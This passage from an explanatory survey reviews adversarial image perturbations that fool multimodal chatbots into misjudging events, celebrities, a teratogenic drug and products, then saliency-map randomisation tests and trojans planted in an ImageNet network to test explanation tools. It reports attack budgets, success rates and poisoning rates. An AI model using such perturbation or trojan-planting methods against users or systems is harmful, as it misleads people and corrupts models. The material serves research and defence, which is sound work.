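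For the first, Zhang and colleagues altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events, such as the Moon landing and the Japanese surrender in 1945, to match the phrase "fake news". They asked each model five times per photograph whether the event was real, for 40 answers per model. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify whether each answer described the event as fake.

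To test mistaken identity, the researchers altered photographs of ten celebrities, shifting each one towards each of the other nine to make 90 pictures. An attack succeeded if the model named the target celebrity, or merely if it failed to name the right one. The table gives the results of both tests.

| Model | Called the event fake | Named the chosen celebrity | Failed to name the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
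| Gemini | 100% | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | declines to name people | declines to name people |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | declines to name people | declines to name people |

(The Gemini row combines two versions, an image-generating one for the historical events and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the celebrities.)

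The first column is hard to interpret because some answers that counted as successes may have come from a model detecting the alteration. When ChatGPT called the Moon landing photograph fake, it explained that the picture looked altered or synthetic, and the picture had been altered. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed models an original picture beside its altered version and asked which one someone had manipulated. Every model picked the right one, citing visible noise. Testing pictures with equally large changes towards an unrelated target would have shown how often detection led to these answers, but the paper reports no such control. A user told that the Moon landing photograph is fake is misinformed either way, but the cause matters to anyone trying to fix the problem.

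The celebrity test is less ambiguous, because noise alone is unlikely to make a model give one particular wrong name. It also shows that hiding a person's identity is much easier than replacing it with another. Alterations meant to make a model mistake one celebrity for another worked more often when both were the same gender, but ten celebrities are too few to establish a pattern.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes named people instead of declining. Zhang and colleagues altered a screenshot of a newspaper report on the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki so that it matched a photograph of Musk. Both models named Musk in every attempt, even though the text of the report named Ahn.

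The remaining two case studies use only a few examples each, so they show that the attacks can work but not how often. In the study of dangerous advice, Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects so that it matched a supplement for pregnant women. In all five attempts, five of the six models answered that the pictured product was safe to take during pregnancy. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave a warning. In the shopping study, all six models recommended a $440 watch over a $50 one until the researchers altered the picture of the cheaper watch to match a Rolex. All six then recommended the cheaper watch.

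Printed text made the attacks harder, because the models read it well. The attack on the drug's packaging needed a budget of 32/255, which is four times the usual one and about an eighth of the range from black to white. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a news page, the attack failed on every model. Even when they altered the whole page, the model gave the right name when the question directed it to the text.

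Long answers can also expose the attack. Grok recommended a pair of worn-out, brandless shoes for their "Air Jordan styling", which might puzzle a user looking at the picture.

All these results concern the model's answer, which is only half of the definition of success. Zhang and colleagues did not test the other half, whether people notice the changes. They accept that attentive users could spot some of them, especially at high resolution, and argue that an attack can do harm even if it fools only some people. That is plausible for misinformation. But their reply to the objection that such attacks are irrelevant depends on users not noticing the changes, and the evidence is weakest on this point.

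### Why training a model to refuse does not help

Developers train chatbots to tell the truth and to decline harmful requests. This training leaves the attack almost untouched, because the model already answers honestly about what it perceives. Write *e* for the image encoder, *h* for the rest of the model, *x* for the picture and *q* for the question. The answer is then

$$a=h\big(e(x),\,q\big)$$

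If a change δ gives the picture exactly the same encoding as a target *t*, then

$$h\big(e(x+\delta),\,q\big)=h\big(e(t),\,q\big)$$

whatever *h* is. Training a model to refuse mainly changes *h*. To refuse a question about the altered drug packet, the model would also have to refuse the same question about a real packet of the supplement, for which "safe" is the right answer.

In practice the two encodings match only approximately, and the models can detect the noise, which shows that some trace of the attack reaches them. Refusal can also work if it covers both the target and the original. A model that never names anyone cannot name the wrong person, but it also cannot help someone with an innocent reason to ask.

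Giving the model more time to reason doesn't reliably help either. Nie and colleagues tried five levels of reasoning effort on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and found no consistent fall in the attack's success rate. On GPT-5.5 the rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high effort, presumably because the model was reasoning carefully about an image it had misperceived. Reverse image search can fail too. Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of Donald Trump to match Musk, and Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk.

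A more robust encoder would address the cause, but most defences against adversarial examples have failed once attackers adapted to them. Alex Robey, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Communications of the ACM that there had been no significant breakthrough in five years. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest changes to the systems around the model. A chatbot could describe what it sees before it gives a verdict, so that users can spot a mismatch. Cameras could sign photographs cryptographically, which would let platforms detect later changes. Platforms could also limit how widely a chatbot's verdicts spread.

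### Are the success rates a lower bound?

Zhang and colleagues call their success rates "strict lower bounds", because a real attacker could try several versions of a picture in private and post only one that works. Suppose each version has a 22% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of five works is then

$$1-0.78^5\approx 0.71$$

A picture that resists one alteration may resist the next, so real attempts are not independent, but extra attempts can only help the attacker. Zhang and colleagues also deliberately chose an old, simple method, so a better one should do more damage.

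Later work by other groups supports this second point. Nie and colleagues paired photographs with randomly chosen targets and compared several attacks under the same perturbation limit of 8/255. They counted an attack as successful if another language model scored the attacked model's descriptions of the altered picture and the target as close enough in meaning. M-Attack, a simple method from 2025 that also uses public CLIP encoders, succeeded 16% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 4% on Claude 4.6. The new attack by Nie and colleagues reached 52% and 40%.

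The same figures are evidence against a broader reading of the claim. Zhang and colleagues selected their originals and targets by hand to suit the attack. Their two large tests of misrecognition used every picture in a set, but they chose the sets. With a randomly chosen original and target, a simple attack may well succeed less often than they report, as M-Attack did. Their results are a fair "lower bound" on what a determined attacker can do with suitable pictures, but they don't show how often an arbitrary altered picture would fool a model.

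Success also depends heavily on the budget. Averaged over six models, the attack by Nie and colleagues succeeded 47.7% of the time at 8/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 81.4% at 16/255. In the celebrity test by Zhang and colleagues, almost no picture produced the chosen name at 4/255. A larger budget makes the attack more reliable but also easier to see, and nobody has measured at what budget ordinary users begin to notice.

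### Tests of newer models

At 16/255, Nie and colleagues succeeded 77.1% of the time on ten frontier models and 81.7% on 14 others. They succeeded least often on ByteDance's Seed 2.0, at 49.2%. The altered pictures also lowered the average accuracy of six models on a standard set of questions about photographs from 60.7% to 16.1%.

The scoring compares only the gist of two descriptions, so an answer could count as a success and still alert a user. Gemini 3.1, for example, described one altered picture as a "surreal, composite image" with a duck over a toy-like structure.

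In August 2026 Jia and colleagues tested models released after Zhang and colleagues' paper. They used 1,000 image pairs for each model, the same budget of 16/255 and a similar scoring method, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table compares some of these models with their predecessors under the new attack and the earlier MPCAttack.

| Model | MPCAttack | Attack by Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 69.6% |
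| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models resisted both attacks somewhat better than their predecessors, and the newer Google model somewhat worse. The results don't suggest that any developer has solved the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse against the new attack than GPT-5.5 did against the older MPCAttack, so continuing to test with MPCAttack would have overstated OpenAI's progress. Claude was better than the other models at recognising real historical events in the tests by Zhang and colleagues but is among the easiest to fool here, so a model's rank evidently depends on the task.

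Jia and colleagues also tested six ways of cleaning a picture before the model receives it, using 100 pairs for each of six commercial models. The attack succeeded 85.5% of the time without cleaning, 80.3% with JPEG compression and 58.7% with DISCO, a network trained to remove adversarial changes. An attack designed around a particular cleaning method might succeed more often against it.

Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to xAI, which makes Grok, on 3 February 2026 and offered to delay publication for two months, but received no reply. They sent that report a month before OpenAI released GPT-5.4, so the report cannot have included all the results in the paper. They mention no report to the other developers.

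## Randomisation tests for saliency maps

The tests described so far search for inputs that a model gets wrong. Saliency maps need a different kind of test because nobody knows which pixels a correct map would mark. By 2018 researchers had proposed at least a dozen methods for drawing these maps, and often judged them by how convincing the maps looked. Adebayo and colleagues instead used the randomisation tests introduced in the first section, which compare a method's maps for a trained network with its maps for a randomised one.

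### Five ways to draw a map

Each method explains a score *S*, usually the logit of one class. The simplest, the gradient map, is the input gradient from the first section:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x)=\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

The three-pixel classifier *m*(*x*) = *x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + 2*x*₃ − 1.6 has the same gradient map, (1, −2, 2), for every image. Gradient times input multiplies each value in the map by the brightness of its pixel. For the image (0.5, 0.2, 0.8), this gives (0.5, −0.4, 1.6), the amount each pixel adds to the score.

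Both maps depend on the gradient at a single point, and that can mislead. Suppose a score rises in step with a pixel's brightness up to 0.5 and then stays flat. If the pixel is at full brightness, its gradient is zero and both maps mark it as irrelevant, although turning it black would lower the score by 0.5. Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, usually all black, to the real image:

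$$E_{\text{IG}}(x)=(x-\bar{x})\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial S\big(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x})\big)}{\partial x}\,d\alpha$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5 and the pixel gets 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the amount it adds to the score. The values in an Integrated Gradients map always sum to the image's score minus the baseline's score.

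Guided Backpropagation changes how the gradient passes back through ReLU units. An ordinary gradient passes through a unit only if the unit was active. Guided Backpropagation also requires the gradient itself to be positive. Suppose the score is 3*h*₁ − 2*h*₂, where *h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁) and *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂), and both units are active. The true gradient is 1 for *x*₁ and −2 for *x*₂. Guided Backpropagation blocks the −2 at *h*₂, so it returns 3 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂. Its maps look cleaner, but they no longer show how the score would change with the input.

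GradCAM works on the last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of small grids $A^k$, each recording where in the image some feature appears. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the score over the grid's *Z* cells, adds the grids together and sets negative totals to zero:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad E_{\text{GradCAM}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Big)$$

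The result is a coarse map of the important regions. Guided GradCAM multiplies this map by the Guided Backpropagation map to add fine detail. SmoothGrad averages the maps for many copies of the image, each with random noise added, and can be combined with any of these methods.

### Scrambling the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues tested these methods on Inception v3, a large ImageNet network, and on two smaller designs, one convolutional and one fully connected. They trained the smaller networks on MNIST digits and on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes.

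The weight test has two versions. The cascading version replaces the trained weights with random ones layer by layer, starting from the output layer, and recomputes the maps after each step until no trained weights remain. This took 17 steps for Inception v3. The other version randomises one layer at a time and keeps the rest as trained, to see which layers a map depends on.

The label test compared the saliency maps of two networks on the same test images. One network was trained normally, and the other was trained on shuffled labels until it got over 95% of its training images right. Since the shuffled labels had nothing to do with the pictures, the second network could only memorise them, and it did no better than guessing on new images.

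They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. Two of the measures used Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order in which the maps rank the pixels. One used signed values and the other ignored the signs. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares average level, contrast and pattern in small patches. The fourth correlates the maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarise the directions of their edges. To learn what a low score looks like, they compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. The average score on each measure was within 0.002 of zero.

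| Method | After randomising weights | After training on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes |
| GradCAM | Changes | Changes, with more scattered patches |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Outline of the object stays, signs change | Outline stays, signs change |
| Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but still marks most of the digit |

Guided GradCAM failed along with Guided Backpropagation, as one would expect, since it multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the GradCAM map. In a separate demonstration with a network that estimates a child's age from bone X-rays, Guided Backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for the trained network and a completely random one.

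GradCAM passed less clearly than the table suggests. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores stayed among the highest, along with those of the two methods that failed. This may be because its maps consist of coarse, smooth patches, with little fine detail for SSIM to compare.

The mixed result for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input has caused the most argument. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of weights had been randomised. The maps also remained considerably similar to the originals as measured by unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and HOG, but the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) lists only two of the tested methods as fully passing.

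### Edges without any training

An edge detector is a classical program that marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. It uses no model or training data, so its output can't explain a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues found that this output closely resembled some saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. When they blanked out everything in a photograph except the edges, the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM looked much the same as before. Someone who knows that the network classified an image as a bird and sees the outline of a bird in the map may easily assume that the outline shows why the network made that classification.

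A linear model shows one way that a picture can get into its own explanation. If the score is *w·x*, the gradient map is just *w*, so random weights turn it into white noise. For Integrated Gradients, the gradient is *w* at every point on the line from the baseline to the image. Its average is therefore *w*, and

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x)=w\odot(x-\bar{x})$$

The published derivation ends with *w*/2 because of a stray factor of α inside the integral. The toy classifier confirms that this is an error. With a black baseline, its map is (0.5, −0.4, 1.6), which sums to 1.7, the same as the score's rise from −1.6 to 0.1. Halving the values would account for only half of that rise. The error doesn't affect the argument, since a map multiplied by one half looks the same.

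With random weights, the map made by multiplying the gradient by the input is a noisy copy of the picture. The effect is strongest for MNIST digits because their background pixels are zero, which makes the product zero there whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying fixed images by random numbers instead of gradients, and found that the structure of the input dominated the result.

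Convolution adds edges in another way. Take a network that slides a single 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the ReLU unit is active and 0 where it isn't. The gradient at a pixel is then

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{n=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+n}\,w_{kn}$$

so it depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine units around the pixel are active. In a uniform area, all the units do the same thing and the gradient is constant. At an edge, some units switch off.

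A one-dimensional strip of pixels shows this. Its brightness values are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, continuing unchanged at both ends. The filter multiplies the left neighbour by −2, the pixel itself by 1 and the right neighbour by 2. Its output is positive everywhere except at the last bright pixel and the first dark one, where it is −0.4 and −1.0, so those two units are off. The gradient along the strip is 1, 3, 2, −2, −1, 1, and it is 1 everywhere except around the edge.

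Different random weights would give different numbers, and this filter would miss an edge from dark to bright. But a real layer has dozens of filters, which together would mark most edges. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out that the SmoothGrad map of a randomised network looks like the output of a noisy edge detector instead of pure noise, and similar effects in deeper networks may explain why. So even a method that passes the weight test can produce outlines that don't depend on training.

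### Keeping the plus and minus signs

Integrated Gradients can pass or fail, depending largely on whether the tester keeps the signs of its attributions. In a 2018 reply, Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the method's inventors, showed that its signed maps pass the cascading test that its unsigned maps fail.

A five-pixel example shows how this can happen. Suppose the image is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), the trained gradient is (2, −1, 3, 2, −1) and the randomised gradient is (−1, 2, 1, −3, 2). Gradient times input gives (0, 0, 0, 2, −1) before randomisation and (0, 0, 0, −3, 2) after it. If we ignore the signs, both maps rank the pixels in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. Keeping the signs reverses the order and gives a correlation of −1. Over many random draws, the signed correlation averages about zero, while the unsigned one stays high because the background pixels always rank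 last.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much of the similarity between the original and randomised maps comes from multiplying by the input. They ran the cascading test on an Inception network using Integrated Gradients, first with the usual factor $(x-\bar{x})$ and then without it. Removing the factor roughly halved the SSIM, and the randomised maps soon looked like noise. The signed rank correlation was close to zero with or without the factor.

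Integrated Gradients did not have this problem with text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues applied it to BERT, an early language model, which had been trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and Integrated Gradients sums its values over that list to give one value per word. This largely cancels the effect of the input, and both versions of the map changed as soon as the top layer was randomised.

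The drawback of leaving out the multiplier is that the map's values no longer sum to the change in the score. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest looking at the map both with and without it. Another option is to measure the input's influence directly. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of an Earth-system model similar to the weather network GraphCast, correlates each map with the input as well as with the maps of five randomised networks. Both Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did well in this study.

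These results mostly rebut the criticism that Integrated Gradients ignores the model, but the criticism still applies to the usual way of displaying its maps. A tool that shows only absolute values hides the signs, which change when the model is randomised, and shows only the magnitudes, which hardly change.

### When one object fills the picture

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that ordinary datasets make the weight test unfair. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the correct map for a trained network should mark the digit, and an untrained network may respond to it too. The two maps could therefore be similar and both be correct. ImageNet photographs, with one centred object, may cause the same problem.

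They built tasks in which a trained network should attend to something that a random one would not. In one, they placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from one group of five classes, which included espresso, so the network had to learn to ignore the other photograph. They trained a ResNet-18 to about 77% accuracy on these pairs. Guided Backpropagation marked both photographs for a random network, but only the espresso for the trained one. It also passed a test on digits with an added rectangle or circle, marking the digit when the network had learned to name digits and the shape when it had learned to name shapes.

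Yona and Greenfeld put this in the language of causal inference, which calls the task a confounder because it affects both the images and the trained model. Their remedy is to average over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(E(x;M_t)-E(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

Here $M_t$ is the network trained on task *t* and *M′* is the random one. For example, the task might be, with equal probability, ordinary digit recognition or spotting digits whose bottom half is missing. Half of the digits in the second task are complete, so a complete digit has a two-thirds chance of coming from the first task and a one-third chance of coming from the second. Guided Backpropagation shows almost no difference on the first task but a large one on the second, so the weighted average isn't zero.

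The experiments refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the model. The average is a weaker defence, because a method that works on a different task doesn't help someone using an ordinary digit classifier. The evidence also consists of example pictures judged by eye. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both pass the revised test, so it gives no reason to prefer either method over the other, and may be too easy to be of much use.

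Test results depend on the network's design as well as the task. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients on three networks that locate objects in photographs. On a visual checklist applied to 15 detections, every method scored 7 points with EfficientDet-D0. With Faster R-CNN, an older network, Guided Backpropagation scored 1 and Integrated Gradients 5. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units, so Guided Backpropagation has nothing to block and becomes the plain gradient. In Faster R-CNN, randomising the weights produced a chessboard pattern that SSIM wrongly registered as similarity.

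### Noise gets an excellent score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that the test rewards noise. For a patch of two maps *A* and *B*, SSIM is

$$\frac{C_1+2\,\bar a\,\bar b}{C_1+\bar a^2+\bar b^2}\times\frac{C_2+2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{C_2+\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)}$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the average values of the two maps in the patch, var and cov stand for variance and covariance, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants. The first fraction is never more than 1. If the maps are unrelated noise, their covariance is zero on average. With variances of 0.05 each and the usual $C_2$ of 0.0009, the second fraction is 0.0009/0.1009, so the expected similarity is about 0.009 at most. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would look almost perfectly sensitive to its weights.

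The calibration by Adebayo and colleagues already contained this result. They correctly took the near-zero scores for noise as proof that a low score means two maps are unrelated, but those scores also mean that noisy methods get low scores simply because they are noisy. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, and they were among the methods that passed. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and average squared difference, so changing the measure doesn't remove the problem.

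They also object that randomising upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no upper layer can, whether trained or random, so an accurate map will leave the grass dark in both cases. Binder and colleagues demonstrated this on VGG-16, an older ImageNet network, using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the final score back through the network, dividing it at each unit among the inputs that contributed. After they randomised everything above layer 12, facial features and the outline of a fish still stood out, while a lake surface stayed dark.

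Strong activations also tend to keep their influence under random weights. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into another unit, and every activation in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second. If the first group's total contribution is positive, the second group's is larger at most about 3% of the time. In networks such as ResNet-34, skip connections carry activations around a layer, so randomising that layer may hardly change the output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one such layer, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes were still clearly correlated with the original scores, so a saliency map that changed completely would have misrepresented the network.

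They also compared the methods on an occlusion test. In each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the 30 patches that a map ranked highest and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, roughly the reverse of the ranking from the weight test.

That reversal is weaker evidence for Guided Backpropagation than it seems. Blurring the most detailed parts of an object would probably lower any good classifier's confidence, so a method could score well by finding outlines. Occlusion scores can also be odd. In tests on VGG-16 in *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026), a random map beat Integrated Gradients on one such measure. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurred images are partly implausible inputs and that different ways of covering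 a patch give different results.

The argument about upper layers also doesn't explain the original failure, because Guided Backpropagation gave nearly the same map even when every layer of Inception v3 was random and no trained lower layers remained. Binder and colleagues agree that randomising a model should change its explanation, but they object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. They would use that measure only to decide whether randomisation had any effect.

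### Two repairs

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two new versions of the weight test. Smooth MPRT (the letters stand for model parameter randomisation test) removes noise before comparing. It adds small random changes to the image *N* times, computes a map for each copy, and compares the averages:

$$q=\rho\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e_i,\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat e_i\Big)$$

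The $e_i$ are maps from the trained network, the $\hat e_i$ are maps from the randomised one, and ρ is a similarity measure such as SSIM. The results changed little once *N* reached 50. This version also randomises the layers from the input upwards, so that no random layer receives input from trained layers below it.

As Binder and colleagues would predict, smoothing made the gradient methods look worse and hardly affected Guided Backpropagation. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank by only about a tenth, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Either noise was a small part of the original result, or averaging 50 copies removes only a small part of the noise.

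Efficient MPRT does without a similarity measure. It sorts a map's values into bins, calculates the share $p_i$ of values in each bin, and uses entropy to measure how evenly they are spread:

$$\xi(e)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,\qquad q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

A fully random network should give a more disordered map, so *q* should be positive. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, *q* is 0.25. Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method performed best on all four, and none produced maps as disordered as a truly random one.

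This version has its own weakness, because a histogram doesn't show where the values were. If randomisation moved all the importance from the cat to the sofa but kept the same mix of high and low values, *q* would be zero, just as it would if the map hadn't changed. A map that was already noisy also can't become much more disordered.

### How much a pass or a failure proves

A map that stays the same when every weight is random contains no information about what the network learned, at least for that image. This makes it unsuitable for debugging the network or finding out how the network connects pictures with labels. The map may still mark the right region, such as the outline of a bird when the network does look at birds, but it would mark the same region for a network that looked only at the sky.

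Before concluding that a saliency method has failed, a tester has to rule out other reasons why its maps stayed similar after randomisation. The tester may have discarded the signs of the saliency values, left trained layers or skip connections in place, or chosen pictures in which any network would respond to the same object. The first two reasons don't explain Guided Backpropagation's failure on ordinary photographs, but the third might.

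Passing proves much less, because it shows only that something about the map changed with the weights, and a map of random dots would change too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which sets out a reporting checklist, calls the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative. Tests with a known right answer are needed to check whether a map marks the pixels that a network actually used.

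### The test in current research

Researchers still regularly use the weight test, but there is no standard way to run it. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations, sorted the measures into 41 groups and found no agreement on which to use. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports results with all the convolutional and linear layers randomised and leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers chosen at random and measures the change on 32 images.

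Whether an explanation passes a randomisation test can depend on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested the explanations built into a medical image classifier. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity between the original and new maps was 0.963, which suggests a clear failure. But the correlation between their rankings of image patches was negative, and the top tenth of patches in each map overlapped by 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose values are all positive and nearly equal. For example, the maps (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.0, 0.9, 1.1) rank their pixels in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.987.

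Saliency maps that look like the output of an edge detector can still depend on what the network has learned. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method that produces such maps. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the maps of trained and fully random networks had a correlation of only 0.278, and the regions they selected overlapped by about 4%.

Zimmermann and Loho reported a new method that barely responds to the test. They split a trained network into two parts that contain only non-negative weights. The difference between the two parts' outputs equals the original network's output. They then applied three kinds of explanation, SplitCAM, SplitGrad and SplitLRP, to the split network. For the weight test, they randomised the last three layers of VGG-16. The table shows how similar the maps were before and after randomisation, with ranges for methods tested at several settings. Deconvolution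 is an older method that Guided Backpropagation builds on.

| Method | HOG | Rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Deconvolution | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| SplitCAM | 0.72–0.80 | 0.10–0.73 | 0.15–0.32 |
| SplitGrad | 0.68–0.80 | 0.15–0.71 | 0.09–0.31 |
| SplitLRP | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45–0.56 |

SplitLRP ranked the pixels in almost the same order after randomisation, yet by SSIM it appears more sensitive than Integrated Gradients. Zimmermann and Loho report this failure and attribute it to the non-negative weights, which make gradients grow so large as they pass back through the network that changes in the last layers have little effect. They also describe SplitCAM and SplitGrad as more sensitive than all the older methods, but their figures support this only for SSIM. On the other two measures, Integrated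 Gradients changed more than most versions of either method.

The trained lower layers could explain some of SplitLRP's stability but not all of it, since Integrated Gradients changed a great deal on the same partly random network. The last three layers of VGG-16 turn its features into class scores, so a map that doesn't depend on them may show where the network detected features but can't show why it predicted one class rather than another.

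## Planted faults and deliberate deception as tests of explanations

To check whether a saliency map marks the right pixels, a tester has to know in advance what the network relies on. Researchers therefore plant a fault by training the network to respond to something they have chosen. They then test whether an explanation method, or a person using one, can find the fault.

### Twelve planted triggers

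In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each fault was a trojan, which makes the network give a particular wrong label when a trigger appears in the picture. They planted the trojans by altering a small share of the training images and training the network on the whole set for two more rounds. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

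Four of the triggers were patches, such as a smiley face pasted over about 8% of the photograph. Altering one training image in 3,000 made the network label 95.8% of new photographs containing the smiley face as "bullfrog". Another four were styles, which redrew the whole photograph in a texture such as that of jellybeans, and these worked 82 to 100% of the time. For the last four, Casper and colleagues left the pixels unchanged and relabelled photographs that already contained a fork, an apple, a sandwich or a donut. These object triggers worked only 31 to 43% of the time.

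They first tested 16 attribution methods, which score the importance of each pixel as saliency maps do. They gave each method 100 photographs containing a visible patch trigger. A perfect map would mark only the patch, so they measured the correlation between each map and the patch's true position. They did the same for an edge detector, which ignores the network, as a comparison. Most methods struggled to beat the edge detector, and only occlusion, which covers parts of the picture and records how the output changes, did so consistently. Five others, including LIME and the plain gradient, were modestly better than the edge detector on average.

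This scoring may be too harsh on some methods. The maps' values ran from −1 to 1, so a map could mark exactly the right pixels and still have zero correlation with the right answer, for example if it gave four trigger pixels the values 1, −1, 1 and −1, and every other pixel 0. But the methods also had a large advantage in being given pictures that contained the trigger, because someone looking for an unknown fault may have no such pictures.

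Synthesis tools start from the wrong label instead of such a picture, and build images that make the network give that label, in the hope that these images will resemble the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing tools. Four were versions of feature visualisation, which adjusts an image to activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. The unit was either the output for the wrong label or one inside the network. The image was built either from waves (the Fourier versions) or by a CPPN, the kind of small network that also made the patterned fooling images. The fifth tool, TABOR, searches for a compact trigger, and the sixth optimises the pixels of an adversarial patch. The seventh, robust feature-level adversaries, adjusts the internal values of an image generator until the generated picture works as a patch.

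They also built two new tools from the seventh. One retrains the generator so that it can produce many different patches. The other, SNAFUE, searches for real photographs that produce similar activity in the network to the generated patches.

To score the tools, Casper and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw ten images per trigger from a single tool, and the tenth saw images from all nine tools. People picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table shows how often people were right, averaged over the four triggers of each type.

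| Tool | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust feature-level adversaries | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| The same, with a retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Feature visualisation, CPPN, output unit | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Feature visualisation, CPPN, inner units | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
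| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Feature visualisation, Fourier, output unit | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Feature visualisation, Fourier, inner units | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| All nine tools together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

On average, no tool helped people identify the trigger half the time, even though every search started from the wrong label that the trigger caused. Someone debugging a real model would not know which of the 1,000 labels to investigate. The best tool also depended on the trigger. People identified the fork 98% of the time with robust feature-level adversaries and 1% of the time with the retrained generator, although the two tools work in similar ways.

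Casper and colleagues also tried replacing the people with CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. CLIP's average confidence in the right answer was no higher than 21% for any tool, so automatic scoring would have missed most of what people could see.

### Bad backgrounds, labels and weights

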